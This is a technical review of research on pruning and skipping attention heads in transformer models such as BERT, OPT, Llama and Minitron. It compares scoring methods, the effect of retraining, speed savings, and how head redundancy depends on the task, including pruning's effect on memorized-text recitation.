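Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021), in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, compared both kinds of pruning on the same models and introduced a method that keeps exactly $K$ heads. The method learns an importance score for each head, adds random noise to the scores, and selects the $K$ highest. During training, each head has a gate between 0 and 1, so that gradients can pass through the selection. A temperature setting gradually pushes the gates towards 0 or 1 until each head is either removed or kept.

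The researchers used this method in two ways. They either froze the trained model and learned only the importance numbers, or trained the model and the importance numbers together. The table gives BERT's accuracy on MNLI.

| Heads left (of 144) | Gradient score, model frozen | Learned choice, model frozen | Voita's gates, model trained | Learned choice, model trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 84.19% | 82.64% | 84.39% | 83.95% |
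| 72 | 82.47% | 82.95% | 83.93% | 83.48% |
| 48 | 79.26% | 79.10% | 83.24% | 83.22% |
| 24 | 47.54% | 70.72% | 81.02% | 81.54% |
| 12 | 40.59% | 56.29% | 76.91% | 79.74% |
| 1 | 34.28% | 43.28% | 62.09% | 61.79% |

All four methods score within two points of one another until about half the heads are removed. With 24 heads left, training the model along with the gates scores more than ten points higher than the best choice of heads for a frozen model.

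The choice of heads also affects how much pruning lowers a model's performance. A German–English translation model with 72 heads had a BLEU score of about 34.6 before pruning. Removing 20 heads chosen by gradient score lowered BLEU to 4.41, while removing 20 chosen by a learned method lowered it only to 33.02, with the same frozen weights in both cases. A sharp fall in a pruning curve can therefore come from a poor ranking of the heads. When a pruned model fails, we know only that it needed something in the set of heads removed. Another set of the same size might have been safe to remove.

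When heads were pruned by the gradient score, this translation model also degraded much faster than the ones Michel and colleagues tested. Its translation score fell to 11.18 after it lost 12 heads, a sixth of the total. Their figure of 20% therefore describes one large model and can't be assumed for others.

A drawback of Voita's method is that $\lambda$ controls the number of heads only indirectly. When Li and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 0.0009 to 0.0014, the number of heads left in BERT fell from 30 to 11. The method never kept more than 117 heads, however small they made $\lambda$.

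Behnke and Heafield (2020), in *Losing Heads in the Lottery*, got worse results with the original code. On English–German translation, they lost 0.3 BLEU with 22% of the heads removed, 2.0 with 53% and 4.3 with 67%. Other learning rates didn't help. Li and colleagues got good results from the same method, so it seems to work but to need careful tuning. Removing 38 of 48 heads, the headline result, is closer to a best case than to what someone should expect on a first attempt.

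### Random heads do nearly as well after retraining

Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020) tested whether it matters which heads are removed if the rest of the model can retrain. In *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, they removed heads at random and then trained the models further, for 30 epochs in translation and 10 for BERT. They repeated each experiment with three random draws.

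Removing 60% of the heads from English–Russian and English–German translation models lowered BLEU by at most 0.15. Keeping only one head in each attention layer, or 13% of the total, lowered it by 1.62 and 1.03 points, respectively. Some pruned models beat the original, by half a point at 25% pruning. The extra training may have improved their scores, in which case the losses from pruning are somewhat larger than these figures suggest.

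Removing half of BERT's heads lowered its score by less than one percentage point on average over four tests. Combining these results with those of Li and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much retraining and the choice of heads each contribute on MNLI.

| How the heads were chosen | About half removed | About 90% removed |
|---|---|---|
| By gradient score, no retraining | 82.47% | 40.59% |
| At random, then retraining | 83.02% | 75.08% |
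| Learned during training | 83.48% | 79.74% |

The comparison isn't exact, because the two groups used different halves of the MNLI validation data and different amounts of training. But at 50% pruning, choosing heads carefully scores about half a point higher than choosing them at random. At 90%, the difference is nearly five points, while retraining raises the score by more than 30.

Budhraja and colleagues also tested whether it helps to keep the heads that earlier work considered important. For translation, they kept more heads in the layers that Voita and colleagues had found to matter most, then tried keeping fewer there. At 75% pruning, keeping more scored 28.48 and keeping fewer scored 28.35. At 50%, keeping fewer was better, with 29.35 against 29.01. It also made no consistent difference whether they removed most heads from the encoder, the decoder or the encoder–decoder attention,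 although without retraining the encoder–decoder heads are by far the most sensitive to pruning.

The paper's title overstates what this experiment can show. "Importance" here means importance by location. The researchers chose heads at random within each layer and never tested a score for individual heads, such as the gradient score or the output norm. They did find that location mattered in BERT, where removing all the heads from the middle layers was worse than removing them from the same number of top and bottom layers in 14 of 16 comparisons.

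#### Retraining the parts that scored worst

In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) fine-tuned BERT on nine tasks and used gradients to score each attention head and feed-forward network. They repeatedly removed the lowest-scoring ones as long as the model kept 90% of its performance. The surviving parts formed the "good" subnetwork. A "bad" subnetwork contained the removed parts plus enough randomly chosen survivors to match the good one's size, and a third subnetwork was chosen at random.

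They measured each subnetwork as it was, then reset it to BERT's pretrained weights and fine-tuned it again. Each table entry shows the score before and after retraining. In SST-2 the model classifies sentiment, in QNLI it judges whether a sentence answers a question, in CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical, and in STS-B how similar two sentences are. The CoLA and STS-B scores are correlations with human judgments, and the others are accuracies.

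| Test | Full model | Good | Random | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.84 | 0.76 → 0.80 | 0.64 → 0.79 | 0.60 → 0.80 |
| SST-2 | 0.93 | 0.84 → 0.87 | 0.69 → 0.89 | 0.62 → 0.86 |
| QNLI | 0.92 | 0.83 → 0.89 | 0.69 → 0.84 | 0.63 → 0.77 |
| CoLA | 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.50 | 0.43 → 0.42 | 0.34 → 0.41 |
| STS-B | 0.89 | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.53 → 0.79 | 0.32 → 0.61 |

Before retraining, the gradient score clearly separates useful parts from less useful ones. After retraining, the difference between the two groups disappears on MNLI and nearly disappears on SST-2, but remains on the other three tests. So parts with low scores can still learn a task, and a low score measures only what they currently contribute to the model.

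Most of the subnetworks contained over half the model, so the "bad" ones had to share some parts with the "good" ones. Prasanna and colleagues also tried much smaller subnetworks without this overlap, made up of about 10–30% of the weights. The good version contained only parts that had survived in all five training runs. After retraining, the good, random and bad versions scored about the same on MNLI (0.76, 0.75 and 0.77), but the good version scored much higher than the other two on CoLA (0.49, 0.15 and 0.13) and STS-B (0.80, 0.12 and 0.13).

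This study pruned heads and feed-forward networks together, so its results aren't about heads alone. The two also interact, since pruning only heads left 22% of them on one test, while pruning feed-forward networks as well left 49%. A head that can be removed from an otherwise complete model may therefore be needed in a smaller one.

### What these results mean for importance scores

When a model is retrained after losing no more than about half its heads, a good importance score helps little on tests like MNLI, because removing heads at random works almost as well. None of these papers measured output norms, but a score based on them would face the same limit. Showing that a score works after retraining requires random removal as a control.

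Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that choosing heads by score beat random removal in models that got no further training, so these doubts don't apply to such models. The doubts apply less to very heavy pruning, and hardly at all to tests such as CoLA.

Head scores from one fine-tuned copy of a model don't reliably apply to another. Prasanna and colleagues fine-tuned BERT five times on each task, with different random starting values for the final classifier. Agreement between runs on which heads survived pruning was 0.15 to 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most heads had similarly low scores, so small differences between runs could reorder them. *Picking the Underused Heads* (2023) also reports that scores in BART-large, a text-generation model, changed with the random seed and the learning rate, although some heads scored low every time. Averaging scores over several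 runs would identify those heads more reliably.

The surviving heads in BERT also didn't look specialized. Prasanna and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.015) between surviving every run and having an attention pattern that could carry grammatical information. This seems to contradict Voita and colleagues, but *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* suggests an explanation. Voita and colleagues let the other heads adapt during pruning, which may favor survivors with clear roles, while the gradient score treats the other heads as fixed.

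### Scoring again after every removal

Guo and Sheridan (2026), in *Greedy-Gnorm*, return to pruning without retraining. They argue that removing one head makes the other heads' scores outdated, because it changes their gradients. Their method removes the head with the lowest score, recalculates every score and repeats. Rescoring should also help protect duplicate heads.

Their score multiplies three gradient norms, one for each of the head's query, key and value matrices:

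$$S_h = \lVert G_Q^{(h)}\rVert \cdot \lVert G_K^{(h)}\rVert \cdot \lVert G_V^{(h)}\rVert$$

The method uses gradients of the length of the model's output vector, so it needs no correct answers. The table shows results for four models, with the numbers of heads removed calculated from the parameter counts that Guo and Sheridan report.

| Model and test | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
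|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, financial sentiment | 117 of 144 | 96.82% | 90.08% |
| RoBERTa, sentiment of tweets | 245 of 384 | 87.80% | 86.40% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, identifying the language | 105 of 144 | 99.73% | 90.97% |
| ALBERT, MNLI | 3 of 12 | 84.48% | 77.76% |

Pruning without retraining left BERT with about 19% of its heads and roughly tripled its error rate, from 3.2% to 9.9%. ALBERT uses the same 12 heads in every layer, so deleting one removes it from all 12 layers. Deleting three lowered its score by almost seven points.

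It isn't clear how much of the BERT result comes from rescoring. Guo and Sheridan compared their method with random removal and with attention entropy calculated only once. They didn't compare it with the gradient score of Michel and colleagues, or with their own score calculated only once. Li and colleagues had already recalculated the gradient score as they removed heads, and BERT still fell to 47.54% on MNLI with 24 heads left. Financial sentiment may be an easier test than MNLI.

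The product of norms is also likely to give a low score to a head that puts nearly all its weight on one token, because the head's query and key gradients are then close to zero. This is helpful when the token is an attention sink, but a positional head that always attends to the previous word would also score low, even if the model relied on it.

### Why a model trained with many heads may need so few

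One explanation is that extra heads help during training and matter less afterwards. According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, some parts of a randomly initialized network happen to start with weights from which they can learn well. A model with more heads is more likely to contain such parts, and after training, the other heads can be removed.

Behnke and Heafield pruned a Turkish–English translation model with 144 heads. They trained it for 12,000 batches and saved a copy. They then trained it for another 8,000 batches, removed the eight heads with the least concentrated attention, and reset the remaining weights to their saved values. They repeated this cycle of training, removal and resetting until they had removed as many heads as they wanted, then finished training the remaining model. With 72% of the heads removed, the average BLEU score was 0.1 lower than the original model's. With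 83% removed, it was 0.7 lower.

Behnke and Heafield then tested whether the starting weights mattered by giving pruned layouts of a small English–German model new random weights and training them from scratch. With 75% of the encoder heads removed, the pruned model lost 0.2 BLEU and the one with new weights lost 0.6. The gap was between 0.2 and 0.4 at every pruning level they tried. Voita and colleagues saw a similar gap in their news model with 26 of 144 heads left. The pruned model scored 28.90 BLEU and the same layout trained from scratch scored 28.41, compared with 29.6 for the full model. Behnke and Heafield's experiment is cleaner because the models of Voita and colleagues had already finished training once before pruning began.

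Starting with more heads helps, but by less than half a BLEU point. The explanation must mainly be that these models had more heads than the task required. Behnke and Heafield tested this directly by training English–German models with different numbers of heads per layer, keeping the size of each head fixed. Models with 16 heads per layer scored 30.1 BLEU, those with eight scored 30.4, those with four scored 29.8 and those with two scored 29.5, so training with two heads instead of 16 lowered the score by only 0.6 points.

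A model with 16 heads may use all of them for work that two could do, so heads can be spare without being idle. Removing most of them at once would then do a lot of damage, and retraining would repair most of it, which is roughly what the experiments on translation models and BERT found. Pruning with retraining therefore shows how many heads a task requires, but gives only an upper limit on how many were doing nothing.

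The tests themselves also make heads look more dispensable. Four encoder heads were enough to translate subtitles, which averaged eight tokens per sentence. News sentences averaged 24 tokens and needed ten heads for a similar loss in quality. On MNLI, BERT scored about 62% with only one attention head in the entire model. A baseline that averages word vectors, ignoring their order, scores 57%, so the one head may do little more than combine word vectors.

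Prasanna and colleagues think the most likely reason their "bad" subnetworks did so well is that the tests were easy. In a control experiment that supports this, they took a BERT with random weights and no pretraining, pruned it at random and fine-tuned it. It scored 0.63 on MNLI and 0.78 on SST-2, but learned almost nothing on CoLA (0.00) and STS-B (0.14), the two tests on which the choice of parts mattered most.

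## Using head scores to make language models smaller or faster

Engineers use output norms to choose which heads to delete permanently, usually before retraining the model, and which to skip while the model is running. Skipping is harder because it saves time only if engineers can predict a head's norm before the model computes that head.

### Minitron

Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, made Nvidia's Minitron models by pruning Nemotron-4 15B, which has 15.6 billion parameters. They scored each head $i$ by

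$$F_{\text{head}}^{(i)} = \sum_{B,S}\big\lVert \mathrm{Attn}(XW_{Q,i},\,XW_{K,i},\,XW_{V,i})\big\rVert_2$$

where $X$ is the input to the layer and the sum runs over the texts $B$ in a calibration set of 1,024 samples and the positions $S$ in each text. This is the output norm before projection, added up instead of averaged.

A plain sum wasn't always the best way to combine the norms, so the researchers compared nine alternatives. They chose the mean across positions and the Euclidean norm across texts, which gave a loss of 7.18 after pruning and before retraining. Using the Euclidean norm across positions too gave 8.73. That version gives extra weight to positions with unusually large outputs, so the result favors using the mean across positions. But the researchers changed the scores of neurons and embedding channels at the same time, so the difference can't be attributed to the head scores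 alone.

A loss of 7.18 is a perplexity of about 1,300, so the pruned model is useless until it is retrained. Retraining used distillation, in which the pruned model learns to match the original model's token probabilities. After training on 1.8 billion tokens, a model pruned to the same size had a loss of 2.05, or a perplexity of about 8. The final models were trained for much longer.

| Model | Heads in each of 32 layers | Retraining tokens | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
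|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 15B | 48 | none | 66.6% | 48.5% | 35.4% |
| Minitron 8B | 48 | 94 billion | 63.8% | 51.3% | 31.6% |
| Minitron 4B | 24 | 94 billion | 58.6% | 24.1% | 23.3% |

The 8B model kept every head, although the search for its design also allowed 32 per layer. The 4B model kept 768 of the original's 1,536 heads, and its GSM8K score was half the original's. Its residual stream is also half as wide, and its feed-forward networks have 9,216 neurons instead of 24,576, so any of these cuts could have lowered the score.

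The 4B model also doesn't show that the deleted heads did nothing, because Muralidharan and colleagues retrained it and modified the surviving heads. They added to each surviving head the difference between it and one of the pruned heads, and they report that this improved accuracy.

Nvidia's researchers later applied the recipe to Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*. All three resulting models have as many heads per layer as the originals. For two of them, the researchers narrowed the residual stream and the feed-forward networks. The narrowed Llama model has 4.5 billion parameters and scored 60.5% on MMLU after retraining on 94 billion tokens, compared with 65.3% for the original. The narrowed Mistral model has 8.4 billion parameters and scored 69.5% after retraining on 380 billion tokens, slightly above the original's 69.0%.

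The third model omits 16 of Llama's 32 layers, and with them half of its heads. It ran 2.7 times as fast as the original, but its GSM8K score fell from 48.6% to 16.8%. The narrower Llama ran 1.8 times as fast as the original and scored 41.2%. Only one of these five Minitron models has fewer heads per layer than its parent. The pruning method used the norm score, but most of the savings came from other changes.

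### Moving heads out of deleted layers

Huawei's Pangu Team used the same norm score in *Pangu Light* (2025) to compress a 38-billion-parameter model. They ranked the query heads separately in each layer and pruned them within their key-value groups, leaving the shared keys and values in place.

The method also uses the score to decide which heads to keep from layers it deletes. Before deleting a layer, it ranks that layer's key-value groups together with those of the previous layer, using the average norm score of each group's remaining query heads. The top-ranked groups from the two layers then form the attention part of the layer that stays.

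In a model pruned to 11 billion parameters and retrained on 21 billion tokens, moving groups of heads out of the deleted layers raised the average score on six tests from 30.2 with the Minitron method to 33.1. MMLU rose from 33.4 to 39.8. These gains suggest that some heads in the deleted layers were worth keeping. The team didn't try moving randomly chosen groups, so it isn't clear how much the norm score helped.

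The final models were retrained on 300 billion tokens, with the original model as the teacher. The table shows their speed on Huawei's own chips, average score on six reasoning tests, and individual scores on two of those tests, AIME 2024 (a high-school mathematics competition) and LiveCodeBench (a programming test).

| Model | Tokens per second | Average | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
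| Original, 38B | 1,631 | 82.0 | 80.0 | 70.2 |
| 1.6 times as fast | 2,585 | 81.6 | 75.9 | 69.9 |
| 2.1 times as fast | 3,403 | 81.1 | 75.7 | 66.9 |
| 4.2 times as fast | 6,831 | 79.6 | 73.1 | 64.3 |

Average scores fell very little, but scores in mathematics and programming fell more. The team also pruned layers, channels and neurons, so again the results don't show how much of the drop came from removing heads.

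### Removing attention from the last layers

Liu and Liu (2025), in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, pruned four models without retraining them. They doubted that existing scores could reliably pick out redundant heads, so they chose by position instead and removed the queries and keys from the last few layers. In those layers a token can no longer attend to other tokens. The layer adds only the token's own projected value, multiplied by a number $\alpha$:

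$$H_{\text{new}} = H + \alpha\,H\,W_V W_O$$

They argue that late layers tolerate this because token vectors become more alike with depth. If all the vectors in a layer point almost the same way, every query matches every key about equally well. The attention weights are nearly uniform, so the head averages values that are already similar.

They add $\alpha$ because averaging changes the length of vectors, so a layer that stops averaging would add vectors of the wrong size to the residual stream. To set $\alpha$, they start at the last layer, try values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, keep the one with the lowest perplexity, and then move down a layer. The search took under two hours on one GPU.

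Removing the queries and keys lowered accuracy much more in the first layers than in the last. With $\alpha$ fixed at 1, removing them from the last eight layers of Llama 3.1 8B lowered its average on six multiple-choice tests from 65.6% to 60.4%. Removing them from the first eight layers instead lowered it to 32.7%.

The values of $\alpha$ suggest a different explanation, though. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method nearly deletes attention from seven of the eight layers. The search chose 0.8 in the last layer and then, going down, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0 and 0. The attention part therefore adds nothing in three layers, and a fifth or less of the token's own value in four others.

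Setting $\alpha = 1$ gave 1.3% on GSM8K, compared with 36.2% for the searched values. If the token vectors were almost parallel, $\alpha = 1$ should have worked, because a token's own value would be a good substitute for the average. Attention sinks explain the result better. A head that attends mostly to the first token outputs a very short vector, whereas the current token's own value is probably much longer, so the model does better when $\alpha$ shrinks it. This explanation also fits the small attention outputs that Saikumar and Varghese measured in the late layers of LLaMA-13B.

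The table shows the results with the searched values. The last column gives the best score among the other pruning methods Liu and Liu tested, with the same share of heads removed.

| Model | Layers pruned | Six multiple-choice tests | Five tests with generated answers | Best other method, generated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 of 32 | 65.6 → 64.0 | 43.1 → 31.1 | 20.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 of 32 | 65.7 → 64.6 | 39.1 → 32.0 | 22.1 |
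| Qwen2-7B | 4 of 28 | 67.6 → 66.8 | 49.3 → 38.2 | 34.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 of 42 | 69.1 → 69.0 | 51.2 → 36.6 | 18.1 |

Multiple-choice averages fell by at most 1.6 points, but scores on generated answers fell by 7 to 15. Sok and colleagues found the same kind of gap when they removed heads by sink score. In the most extreme case, Gemma 2 9B pruned with Wanda-SP gained 0.4 points on the multiple-choice tests while its GSM8K score fell from 68.3% to zero.

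### Scoring heads without running the model

Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Magnitude Profile Pruning*, use only the weights. They calculate the norm of each row in a layer's query, key and value matrices, and of each column in the output projection. If a matrix's norms have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a row or column with norm $r$ gets

$$\max(0,\; r - \mu - 2\sigma)$$

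and a head's score is the sum over its rows and columns. In grouped-query models, the query heads of a group split the score of their shared keys and values equally. The method keeps heads with unusually large weights, on the theory that these heads are specialized, and prunes the ordinary ones.

The table shows perplexity on WikiText-2 after pruning without retraining. Dewage and colleagues don't report the perplexity of the unpruned models.

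| Model | Heads removed | Weights only | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 12.5% | 18.5 | 28.5 |
| OPT-6.7B | 25% | 27.9 | not reported |
| OPT-6.7B | 50% | 152 | not reported |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 12.5% | 20.4 | 11.1 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 25% | 41.4 | 17.7 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 50% | 7,227 | 47.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.5% | 22.5 | 93.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 25% | 121 | 13.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 1,072 | 54.1 |

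The weights-only score did best on OPT-6.7B, but on the two newer models it did considerably worse than the gradient score in five of six comparisons. Its results also depend on the cutoff. Raising the cutoff from 2 to 2.5 standard deviations lowered perplexity for LLaMA-3-8B at 50% from 7,227 to 283, but raised it for Mistral from 1,072 to 2,479.

Some of the comparison results look unreliable. In the table, removing a quarter of Mistral's heads by gradient score left a far better model than removing an eighth. Another baseline, adapted from Wanda, had a perplexity of 1,608 on LLaMA-3-8B with 12.5% of heads removed, whereas Sok and colleagues got 8.50 on the similar Llama-3.1-8B with their own version of Wanda. Sok and colleagues protected the first and last layers, which may explain part of the difference. The weights-only score is therefore useful as a quick first guess when someone can't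 run the model, but relying on it for heavy pruning is risky.

### Predicting which heads will be quiet

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Deja Vu*, first tested how many heads a model could skip if the norms were known in advance. They ran texts through Meta's OPT models with 30 to 175 billion parameters, recorded which heads had large output norms, and then ran the same texts again using only those heads. The predictions stayed similar with about 80% of the heads left out on average. The heads they left out differed between texts.

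In actual use, each layer of the model has a small two-layer network that predicts which heads will have an output norm above a threshold. This network takes the current token's vector as input and was trained on labels from full runs of the model on 500 text samples.

Even a small predictor can take more time than it saves if the model has to wait for it, so the predictor selects the heads for the next layer while the current layer is still running. This works because the residual stream changes slowly from layer to layer. In OPT-175B, its vectors in neighboring layers have a cosine similarity of about 0.99.

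Skipping heads also leaves gaps in the stored keys and values. If a head is off at token 50, the model doesn't compute that token's key and value, but the same head may need them at token 60. Liu and colleagues save the layer's input at token 50 and compute the missing key and value from it if the head is on at a later token.

Skipping about half the heads of OPT-175B, chosen by their predicted norms, raised perplexity on WikiText from 10.82 to 10.87 and hardly changed accuracy on seven other tests. The prediction has to use context. Choosing heads and neurons from the token's original embedding alone lowered accuracy even at 50% sparsity.

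#### Smaller models tolerate less

Sedghi, Pal and colleagues trained similar predictors for smaller OPT models in *Early Prediction of Dynamic Sparsity in Large Language Models*. The table gives perplexity on WikiText when the predictor uses the input to the current layer.

| Model | No heads skipped | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 13.5 | 13.5 | 25.9 | 149.4 |
| OPT-2.7B | 11.4 | 11.5 | 15.8 | 109.2 |
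| OPT-6.7B | 10.0 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 128.0 |

Skipping a quarter of the heads barely raised perplexity, but skipping half raised it noticeably. Using the previous layer to predict which heads to skip worked about as well. Using the previous token was worse, with a perplexity of 31.6 for the smallest model with half the heads skipped, but it gives the computer more time to prepare.

Sedghi and colleagues also tried replacing the outputs of the lowest-norm heads in OPT-1.3B with their averages over a training set, but this worked no better than setting them to zero. That isn't surprising, because the average of short vectors is also short. The result doesn't apply to heads with long, constant outputs.

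Much of the damage at 50% probably comes from prediction errors. In *Polar Sparsity*, Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues (2025) kept only the 30% of heads in each layer with the largest measured norms. Perplexity rose by 5% in OPT-66B and by 37% in OPT-6.7B, less than the 67% rise from skipping only half of OPT-6.7B's heads by predicted norm. The two groups used different parts of WikiText, but the gap is large.

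#### Predicting something other than the norm

A predictor can also learn to estimate a gradient-based score. *ShadowLLM* (Akhauri, AbouElhamayed and colleagues, 2024) trained one on the product of each head's output and its gradient, measured in advance on example texts. It used a single predictor near the start of the model instead of one per layer. The table shows results for OPT-13B with about half of its heads and neurons removed.

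| Method | Time | Average accuracy on seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2,609 ms | 58.3% |
| Same parts removed for every input | 2,014 ms | 55.3% |
| Norm predictor in each layer, as in *Deja Vu* | 2,981 ms | 59.3% |
| One gradient-based predictor | 2,562 ms | 61.2% |

The model with norm predictors was 14% slower than the full model, and the gradient-based version was only 2% faster. Removing a fixed set of parts reduced running time by 23% but lowered accuracy by three points. These results don't show that removing half the model improves it, because Akhauri and colleagues trained the predictors on examples from the same seven tests, which may have favored parts useful for those tasks. On WikiText, a different kind of text, the gradient-based predictor still did better than the norm predictor.

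### Why removing heads often saves so little

Attention heads hold a modest share of a model's parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, deleting one query head removes about 1.05 million of 8 billion parameters. Deleting a tenth of its 1,024 heads would make the model about 1.3% smaller, or slightly more if the deleted heads include whole groups. Dewage and colleagues calculate that deleting half the heads removes about 16% of the parameters in a model with ordinary attention and about 8% in one with grouped-query attention.

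Heads take up a larger share of the running time, but still a minority of it for short texts. Liu and colleagues measured how long OPT-175B takes to generate one token after a 128-token prompt. Of the 40 milliseconds, attention took 13, the feed-forward networks took 19, and communication and other work took 8. Halving the attention time would therefore save at most 16% of the total. Skipping 12% of the heads, the average that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reached on MMLU, would save at most 4%, before subtracting the time a predictor would take.

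Even that saving requires an engineer to cut the heads out of the matrices or write code that skips them. Dewage and colleagues set the weights of half the heads to zero without removing the heads, and running times ranged from slightly slower to 3.5% faster.

Pruning attention speeds up a model more on long texts, because the computation needed to compare every token with every other grows with the square of the text's length, while the computation in the feed-forward networks grows in proportion to it. When Liu and Liu removed the queries and keys from eight layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the model processed a 1,024-token text 4% faster and a 65,536-token text 17% faster. Those eight layers also no longer need to store keys and values for later tokens.

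Skipping heads also helps when serving many users at once. The computer loads the model's weights once for the whole batch, so skipping a head for one request doesn't avoid loading its weights if another request needs them. But each request has its own stored keys and values, which make up a growing share of the data to load as batches and texts grow. Shrestha and colleagues therefore compute every head's query, key and value for the new token, so that the stored keys and values have no gaps, and skip only the attention step that reads them. Small predictors trained on output norms choose which heads to skip for each request. The table shows the shares of heads they settled on and the largest speedups.

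| Model | Share of attention kept | Average accuracy on nine tests | Largest speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | 30% of heads | 57.0% → 56.0% | 2.2 times |
| Llama 2 7B | 50% of heads | 60.8% → 59.4% | 1.85 times |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.5% of key-value groups | 72.4% → 71.2% | 1.5 times |

These speedups are for large batches and texts of about 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, and the figure for OPT-66B includes the effect of skipping neurons as well as heads. Skipping heads brings little benefit with small batches.

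Some individual losses were also larger than the averages. Llama 2 7B fell from 41.8% to 35.6% on MMLU. OPT-66B lost nothing there, but it had scored only 26.3% before pruning, barely above guessing, so the test couldn't have measured any damage. The OPT results are therefore a poor guide to how well newer models would work with heads removed.

Grouped-query attention limits the savings further. Llama 3.1 70B has eight query heads in each group, and the computer must load the group's keys and values if any head in the group is active. If half the heads were idle at random, all eight heads in a group would be idle only one time in 256. Skipping a whole group therefore usually means losing some active heads, which is probably why Llama 3.1 70B still needed five of its eight groups in each layer.

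## Heads that are idle on one task and needed on another

Removing a head because its output has a small norm is justified only if the texts used for scoring represent what people will use the model for. Often they don't, and a head that does nothing on encyclopedia articles can still be essential for finding a sentence in a long document.

### Redundant for what?

Michel and colleagues called heads redundant "given the rest of the model", but redundancy also depends on the inputs and on how much loss one accepts. Write $P(M, D)$ for the performance of model $M$ on inputs $D$, and $M \setminus R$ for the model without a set of heads $R$. Given the rest of the model, the heads in $R$ are redundant on $D$ at a tolerated loss of $\varepsilon$ if

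$$P(M, D) - P(M \setminus R,\, D) \le \varepsilon$$

A claim such as "12% of the heads are redundant" has no definite meaning until someone fills in all these terms and names the performance measure. Suppose that removing each of four heads alone costs the following numbers of percentage points:

| Head | Loss on encyclopedia questions | Loss on programming |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 4.0 |
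| C | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.6 |

At a tolerance of 0.5 points, heads A and B are redundant on the encyclopedia questions, A and C are redundant on programming, and only A is redundant on both. At 1 point, D is also redundant on both. If the tolerance is 2 points and applies to the average of the two tests, C also qualifies because its average loss is 1.6, although removing it lowers the encyclopedia score by 3 points. If A and D can each make up for the loss of the other, an engineer can delete either one but not both.

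When the loss has to stay within the tolerance on every test, adding a test can shorten the list of redundant heads but never lengthen it. The number of redundant heads found on one benchmark is therefore an upper limit on the number for any set of tests that includes it.

### Removing 61% of GPT-2-XL's heads

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, looked for heads that a model doesn't need on one benchmark, then tested whether the model could still recite its training data without them. They froze the model's weights and gave each head $i$ a gate that is open if $\sigma(\alpha_i) > 0.5$ and closed otherwise. Here $\alpha_i$ is a learned number and $\sigma$ is a function that maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes

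$$\max(0,\; L_{\text{gated}} - L_{\text{original}} - \log r) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

Here $r$ is the allowed ratio of the new perplexity to the old one. With $r = 1$, which they used, the first term is zero as long as the gated model predicts the text at least as well as the original. The second term rewards closing gates, with $\lambda = 0.0001$. Because an on/off gate has no useful gradient, the program uses the gradient of $\sigma$ instead. Voita and colleagues used gates for a similar purpose, but their other heads could adapt during training, which wasn't possible here.

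They fitted one set of gates on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and tested the pruned models on a separate part of it. For comparison, they removed the same number of heads at random and averaged the results over five draws.

| Model | Heads removed | Original perplexity | With gates | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 729 of 1,200 | 10.08 | 9.16 | 146.82 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | 7.56 | 7.32 | 18.30 |
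| Pythia-6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | 6.90 | 6.73 | 17.20 |

GPT-2-XL thus predicted Wikipedia slightly better with 39% of its heads than with all of them. The gates are 1,200 adjustable settings fitted to Wikipedia text, so they adapt the model to that text, perhaps by removing heads that help with other kinds of writing but worsen predictions on Wikipedia. The result therefore doesn't show that the other 61% were harmful in general.

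Other experiments found that deleting heads can help on a particular task. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) reports significant gains from removing a few heads, and uses a simplified attention model to show how conflict between tasks could produce them. In *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025) removed single heads from four layers of four models and tested the models on 500 mathematics problems. Removing one head from a small Qwen model raised its accuracy on counting and probability by 16%, while removing certain heads in the first layer brought accuracy close to zero. They picked the best head for each subject after seeing the results, so some of the gain is probably luck.

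#### What the pruned models could no longer recite

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro count a passage as memorized if the model, given the passage's first $k$ tokens and always picking the most probable next token, reproduces the following $k$ tokens exactly. The table shows how many memorized passages each model could still reproduce at $k = 32$ after pruning with the WikiText gates.

| Model | Original | With gates | Reduction | Random removal |
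|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 5,540 | 473 | 91.5% | 330 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 20,000 | 2,875 | 85.6% | 4,326 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 20,000 | 3,500 | 82.5% | 4,751 |

So heads that are redundant for predicting Wikipedia are important for reciting training text. Pruning them is useful if the aim is to stop a model from reproducing private or copyrighted text, but a perplexity test alone would not have revealed the drop in recitation.

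The results don't show that the model stores its memories in these heads. Removing heads at random reduced recitation by roughly as much, although it also ruined the models' predictions. Errors also accumulate over 32 tokens. A pruned model with a 92.6% chance of getting each token right would complete only about 8.5% of the passages, the share that GPT-2-XL kept.

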